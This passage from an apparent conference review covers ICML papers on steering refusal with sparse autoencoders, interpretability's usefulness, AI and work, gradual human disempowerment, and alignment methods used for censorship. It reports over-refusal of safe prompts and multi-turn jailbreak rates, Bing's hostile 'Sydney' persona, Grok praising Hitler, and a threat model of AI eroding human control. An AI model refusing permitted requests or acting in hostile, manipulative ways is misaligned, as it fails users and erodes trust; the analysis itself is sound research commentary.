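O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues hoped to make a model safer without retraining it in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. Forcing one of these, number 22373, to a high value made the model refuse more often. The table compares two steering strengths with a baseline, a written instruction to consider safety before answering.

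| | No change | Written instruction | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
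| School maths accuracy (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of safe prompts were predictable, but the collapse in general ability was a surprise. Refusals don't explain it, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model never refused a benchmark question and simply got more of them wrong. Strengthening an unrelated philosophy feature did even more damage and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The problem seems to lie in this kind of steering generally, and a smaller test on a Llama model showed the same pattern.

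The written instruction stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the strongest steering did, and barely reduced accuracy. It stopped fewer single unsafe prompts, though, and made the model refuse more safe ones on XSTest. Most developers would surely still choose it over a method that halves a model's maths score. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier finds a prompt suspicious. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) takes up another approach, forecasting the damage before steering.

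Other steering methods worked in the original papers but often failed on other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three of them in *Steering off Course*. One, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares a model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. It clearly helped the first-generation Llama model used in the original study, but of the nine other models, only Pythia gained much on a test of truthfulness. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers instead rose sharply in probability at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to distinguish them.

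The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A user might show a model five pairs of countries and capitals before asking for another capital. These methods instead compress the examples into a set of numbers and insert those numbers into the model's activations. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on up to 36 models and 11 simple tasks, and counted how often it reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five written examples give. Function vectors did so in 20% of cases with standard settings and in 52% after an extensive search for the best settings. Task vectors did so in 35%, but they worked reasonably well on all seven of the larger models tested, so the failures may matter less for the biggest systems.

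*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings that steering often helps on average but does nothing, or backfires, on particular inputs. The broadest comparison with simpler methods was AxBench, a main-track benchmark by Wu and colleagues subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, it showed that prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do. Together with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, this is a strong reason to try a written instruction first. The results are not much evidence about probes, which are meant to detect something rather than change it.

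### A standard for usefulness

The organisers turned the workshop's discussions into a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful.

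The poster by O'Brien and colleagues is a good test of the scales. It is very concrete, since it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the value to set. Its validation is harder to judge. The researchers tested the action thoroughly and found that it did more harm than most users would accept. If validation means evidence of benefit, the poster scores low, alongside papers that tested nothing. Yet a developer could easily decide not to steer a model this way because of its results, and that would be a decision based on interpretability research. The scales would be better if they separated how well researchers tested an action from how well it worked.

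Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers:

1. Choose a specific problem to solve.
2. Decide who will use the findings.
3. Say what those people should do.
4. Try it, and measure the effect.
5. Use realistic data and large models.
6. Check that the method beats standard baselines, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives explanations its audience can use.

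The last item would have exposed most of the problems with steering described above.

As evidence that the field needs such a standard, they report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to the workshop had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. This is a rough measure, because one reviewer's complaint is enough to count a paper, and other reviewers may have had the same doubt without writing it down. The share across interpretability as a whole is probably higher, since these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop about practical use.

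Orgad and colleagues also blame incentives, since researchers can publish a paper for a new method alone, while reviewers dismiss applications as mere engineering. Access is another obstacle, because most interpretability methods need a model's internal numbers, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private.

### Is usefulness the right goal?

Someone asked the panel how interpretability could win over researchers who doubt its usefulness. According to an attendee's account, one panellist replied that nobody needed to be won over, and that people who don't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs. The audience applauded, and then every panellist conceded that the matter was more complicated.

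David Bau, who had helped present MIB, defended curiosity-driven research in December 2025, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree and want usefulness to be one yardstick, not a condition for all work. Their own examples support Bau's case. An early account of how models store facts proposed no specific action, but it led to methods for editing those facts. The discovery of "induction heads", parts of a network that help it learn from examples in a prompt, later influenced the design of a new architecture called Mamba. A reviewer who applied the checklist strictly might have rejected both. The checklist is much better suited to papers that already claim a practical benefit than to exploratory ones.

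The attendee who described the panel also complained that the discussions neglected domain experts. This attendee works on simple models whose reasoning a person can read directly. One such model, trained on hospital data, rated asthma patients at low risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor would immediately recognize this correlation as misleading, but a computer scientist might not. Wong's applications had likewise depended on two collaborators in astronomy and three in health care. Experts did get a fair amount of attention in the invited programme, where Wallace and Wong both spoke about them, but the small number of medical posters supports the complaint.

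A more technical criticism is that the organisers were reinventing an existing tool. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a "concrete task" remains ambiguous until researchers specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker sees, and the rule for scoring the result. In Hullman's example, an auditor sees a model's prompts and outputs, along with SAE-based explanations, and must decide whether its developers trained it on toxic comments. The auditor scores one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one.

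Researchers can then calculate two limits. The lower one is the best score possible for someone who knows only how common toxic training is. The upper one is the score of someone who uses all the information perfectly. If half of all models had toxic training, the lower limit would be 50%. If the upper limit were only 55%, even a perfect explanation could add no more than five percentage points, and a disappointing result would reflect the task more than the SAE. Hullman also points out that user studies often score people by a rule they were never told, which makes the results nearly impossible to interpret.

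This would improve on the checklist for studies of human decisions. Hullman says the upper limit is the same for every explanation method, because an explanation only repackages information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. That is true if the ideal reasoner already has everything the explanation draws on. But an auditor who sees a few prompts and answers doesn't have the model's activations, so an explanation built from those activations could give the auditor new information. Calculating the limits also requires knowing how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs, which is feasible in a constructed test but seldom in real use. For steering, where no human decision is involved, a direct comparison with prompting is simpler and probably enough.

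The organisers moved the workshop's second edition to COLM, a more specialised conference on language models, and scheduled it for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco. All seven organisers of the second edition co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) again asked for concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and real-world applications. COLM suits the many researchers who work on steering and probes for language models, but it is a less obvious place to meet the doctors and astronomers whose absence Wong had tried to explain.

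## Position papers and side events on safety and society

Researchers in Vancouver argued most openly in the position papers about what AI safety should cover and how governments should regulate AI. *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a listing by the computer-science bibliography dblp, divides the 73 papers into 12 orals with 15-minute talks, 12 spotlight posters and 49 ordinary posters.

The count below uses only titles. A paper counts under safety if its title contains "safety", "alignment", "existential risk", "security", "trustworthy" or "dangerous". It counts under evaluation if its title contains "benchmark" or a form of "evaluate", including "evals". It counts under regulation if its title refers to AI regulation or to a legal matter such as copyright, licensing or due process.

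| | Orals (12) | Spotlights (12) | Posters (49) | All (73) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Regulation | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Any of these | 7 | 3 | 16 | 26 |

One poster, on consumer protection, counts under both safety and regulation. Titles are a rough guide to what a paper is about. The paper by Longpre and colleagues on third-party evaluation counts only under evaluation, although its purpose is largely safety, and two of the other evaluation papers are about benchmarks for graphs.

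ICML held an oral session called "Positions: AI Regulation and Safety" on the afternoon of Tuesday 15 July, where Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) presented *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* at 4:15. Ruth Appel's oral on what AI regulation can learn from social media regulation would also fit the session's name, as would one by Duan and colleagues on legal problems with model licences. On Tuesday morning, according to ICML's schedule, Cullen and colleagues warned that mathematical guarantees of a model's robustness don't yet make it secure. At the same time, Betley and colleagues presented the main-track paper on emergent misalignment in another room.

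### Should AI safety put work first?

The paper by Hazra and colleagues was one of two outstanding position papers, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025). The other proposed that authors rate their reviewers and that reviewers earn formal credit for good work. Hazra and colleagues criticize safety researchers for concentrating on misuse, manipulation and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They argue that the greatest immediate risk may be disruption to people's working lives.

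Their first premise is that AI is already replacing paid work. They cite Demirci and colleagues, who found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out, and that image generators cut posts for image creation by 17%. This is good evidence about online freelance work, but most people don't find their jobs on freelance sites.

The second premise comes from the economics of saving. In standard theory, people save while they work to keep a steady standard of living in retirement, and they base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. If AI breaks careers into gig work and periods of retraining, people can't form such expectations, so they will save more as a precaution and let their spending follow their current pay.

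Third, Hazra and colleagues expect the gains to go to people who own capital. When software supplies a skill cheaply, wages fall for workers who sell it, while investors lose nothing. They also predict that highly skilled workers will do better than others, but their own sources make this doubtful. Felten and colleagues found that better-paid occupations are more exposed to AI, and Hui and colleagues found that generative AI hurt even the most successful freelancers. AI can help exposed workers as well as replace them, so inequality among workers could rise or fall.

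The last premise, about copyright, is that licensing text from millions of authors is so expensive that a company may prefer to use it without permission and pay damages if it loses in court. That choice has become riskier. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026), though the settlement is weak evidence about the cost of training on legally bought books.

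In their preprint, Hazra and colleagues raise the obvious objection that earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and then created new ones, but they don't answer it.

They propose better unemployment insurance and retraining, open models and open data, better detectors of AI-written text, compulsory watermarks, royalties for creators, and a voice for workers in AI policy. The argument for compulsory watermarks is convincing. Each company fears that a watermark would make its output less natural than its rivals', so none will adopt one unless all must. For royalties, they suggest a method based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each contributor according to how much they add, on average, to the result.

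Some of these remedies conflict. Hazra and colleagues say that text from a fine-tuned model is impossible to detect, yet open models are the easiest to fine-tune. An open model may also weaken the companies that dominate AI without helping an illustrator, whose clients can use the model for free.

Hazra and colleagues argue that harm to workers belongs under "safety" because slow economic damage can build up into a catastrophe, an idea they take from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. If they are right, labour is a safety concern. But in their title they go further and say that safety should *prioritize* work. To support that, they would need to compare job losses with dangers such as engineered pandemics, which they don't do. The usual methods for making models honest and harmless also don't help here, because AI displaces workers when it works as its developers intended. Safety researchers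 could usefully measure which jobs models can do, but most of the remedies are work for legislators and unions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat the loss of work as the start of something much worse. (The ICML version has the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.) Their argument runs as follows:

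1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less visible and perhaps more important reason is that they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. AI will offer a cheaper and better substitute in almost every role, and competitors will displace anyone who refuses to use it.
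4. Economies, cultures and states will then drift away from what people want, and the drift in each will make the others worse.
5. Eventually people will be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

No AI has to plot or seize anything for this to happen.

People influence what the economy produces through the income they earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If wages shrink, people lose some of that influence. They might still live comfortably on investments or state payments, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy.

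The cultural mechanism is less familiar. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out along with those people. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with it spread online and entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but this cultural pattern spread partly through machines.

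States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an unpopular government risks a revolt. Automated police and armies would remove both checks. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Their best evidence for the second premise is therefore these countries, but it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast at least part of the dependence that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its government and army, and the argument is about a state that would not need them at all.

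Kulveit and colleagues also answer the historical objection that Hazra and colleagues left open. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that these systems keep each other in check, for instance because a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They argue that this would only shift the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their living just when it no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would have to rely on its goodwill.

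In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as too passive, considering only feedback that makes the risk worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. Jedlička expects anticipation of very advanced AI to be enough to cause upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives, and calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

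This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that surveillance could stop protests before they start, and that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken regulation. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which used its money to shape policy and culture for decades. The example also supports Jedlička, since many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early resistance, but not to expect it to succeed.

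Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because countries that hold back may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

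### The case against AGI as a goal

For Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, the trouble starts with what researchers aim for. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same term for different goals and wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that has no clear meaning.
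- Definitions of intelligence look neutral but contain judgments about which abilities matter.
- Money, fashion or luck determines the field's goals, with too little regard for merit.
- Researchers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it should be good at.
- Affected communities, other disciplines and poorer laboratories have little say.

Their best example is OpenAI, which publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one definition and not the other.

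Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many goals instead of one, and including more people in choosing them. They show convincingly that the six problems exist, but their evidence that the pursuit of AGI causes them is weaker. Several of their examples would be just as bad without it. For instance, researchers also chase high scores on narrow benchmarks, and the face-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas had nothing to do with AGI.

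Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the opposing view that a better definition of AGI would be enough. Morris and colleagues, for instance, proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that people want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped to rescue. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and doesn't meet their own demand for specificity.

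Their advice is still useful to safety researchers, who can often name the ability or effect that worries them. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, need to assume only that AI will outcompete people in most roles, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The field has not reached agreement, and the same track gave a spotlight to *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, by Han and colleagues.

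### Consumer protection as a safety law

*Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety* (Booth, 2025) argues that the United States could give companies a reason to build safer AI by enforcing and strengthening consumer protection laws, which already forbid various unethical business practices. Booth considers an entirely new set of AI safety laws valuable but hard to write and easy to evade, and she rejects the view that AI safety needs one. She also argues that consumer protection is more than red tape, since decades-old laws have already curbed some bad practices in AI and Americans' readiness to sue makes such laws effective.

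The political climate soon became less favourable. On 23 July 2025, four days after ICML ended, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for rolling back regulations on AI companies, as Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) noted in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*

Yet the old laws did reach the largest AI developers. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that the agency was using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices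 (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

This supports Booth's central claim, since the FTC could start asking about safety without a new AI law, and a company under investigation expects that it may have to redesign its products. But an inquiry doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and it's too early to know whether any model will become safer. Consumer law also has gaps. Rules against deception penalize companies for breaking promises, so a cautious company might promise less. And the victims of a cyberattack carried out with AI may never have been the developer's customers. "Inalienable" is too strong a word for a defence that depends on the priorities of the agency's leaders, and Booth herself calls for protecting these laws from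 deregulation.

### The Post-AGI workshop and the socials

Kulveit and three of his co-authors, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas, organised a separate workshop, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, on the questions their paper raised. An equilibrium here is a stable state that society might settle into after AGI. The workshop took place on 14 July with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The institute's recap is titled *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

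Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked in the opening talk whether goodness can compete. He imagined "locusts", agents who use every available resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith distinguished several versions of the problem. In one, making AI safe takes time and money, so careful developers fall behind. In another, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race, and the classic solution is for the parties to make commitments they can trust.

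A more hopeful possibility is that good agents can avoid losing by copying whatever strategy works for bad ones, unless their values forbid it. Someone who won't lie, for example, can't copy a successful liar. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, a longer version of the talk, focuses on these built-in disadvantages, which Carlsmith treats as the hardest form of the problem. One classic answer is to restrict the competition, but this requires an authority strong enough to restrain everyone.

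Fazl Barez, who also sat on the interpretability workshop's panel, spoke about what such an authority might do with AI. Barez listed four politically dangerous features of AI systems: they take in huge amounts of data, they don't explain their conclusions, they make decisions with no person involved, and they act too fast for democratic oversight. Barez also asked which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens.

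Schaeffer's doubt about platitudes concerned a talk by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, who argued that under enough competition even harmless-looking technologies can reduce people's welfare by giving an advantage to states that treat their citizens badly. The doubt is understandable, because the claim is trivial if "enough competition" just means however much it takes to produce this result, and otherwise it needs detailed historical evidence. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied to MacInnes's argument with a model in which two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves welfare. The number of rivals may therefore matter as much as the technology.

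In *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, and worried that the event would make experts look calmer and better prepared than they are. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers announced a third for May 2026 in Berkeley.

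Two evening socials were more for networking and recruiting. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's research body on AI risks, held one about 20 minutes' walk from the convention centre, and the registration page lists 347 attendees. The institute had nearly 90 technical staff at the time and was hiring. The governance workshop held the other on 19 July, with 225 attendees, according to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025). Several governments' AI safety institutes held a recruiting happy hour there. Both attendance figures come from registration pages, not headcounts, and many people may have gone to both events.

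### Alignment as a tool for censors

The outstanding position paper of 2026 criticised alignment research from a different direction. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for stopping a model from giving bomb-making instructions work equally well for stopping it from discussing a massacre. Their concern is with people who misuse alignment on purpose, as Ball and Hackemann stress on the paper's website, and not with AI that pursues the wrong goals by accident. They describe three stages at which a developer can control a model, with examples of political use at each:

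| Stage | Effort | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Very high | Fundamental | Chinese companies remove text that contains politically sensitive keywords |
| Training the model on preferred answers | Moderate to high | Persistent, but possible to undo | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
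| Instructions and filters while the model runs | Low to moderate | Superficial | Changes to the hidden instructions of Elon Musk's Grok moved its answers towards his views |

The Grok example also shows that such control can be crude, since some of the changes led the model to praise Hitler. Filtering, by contrast, can spread unnoticed. Western models give somewhat censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through government censorship.

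These cases show that censors use the same kinds of methods as alignment researchers. They are weaker evidence that alignment research has made censorship more effective, because keyword filters are much older than chatbots and a government can ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. The argument is stronger for research on jailbreaking, because if researchers make refusals impossible to bypass, people under a repressive government lose a way to get forbidden information from a model.

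Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because unsafe models also hurt people. They call for competition among many models, more openness about how developers align them, and tests that reveal political bias and suppressed information without the developer's help. The tests are the most promising proposal, since a government that orders censorship is unlikely to disclose it. They also want researchers to write honestly about how others could misuse their work, and they criticise ICML for offering authors a stock sentence to use instead.

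ICML still gave them the prize. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that the track's two chairs read all the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically. Li Qiwei and colleagues received an honourable mention for a paper arguing that technical research on deepfakes neglects the victims of non-consensual sexual images made with AI.
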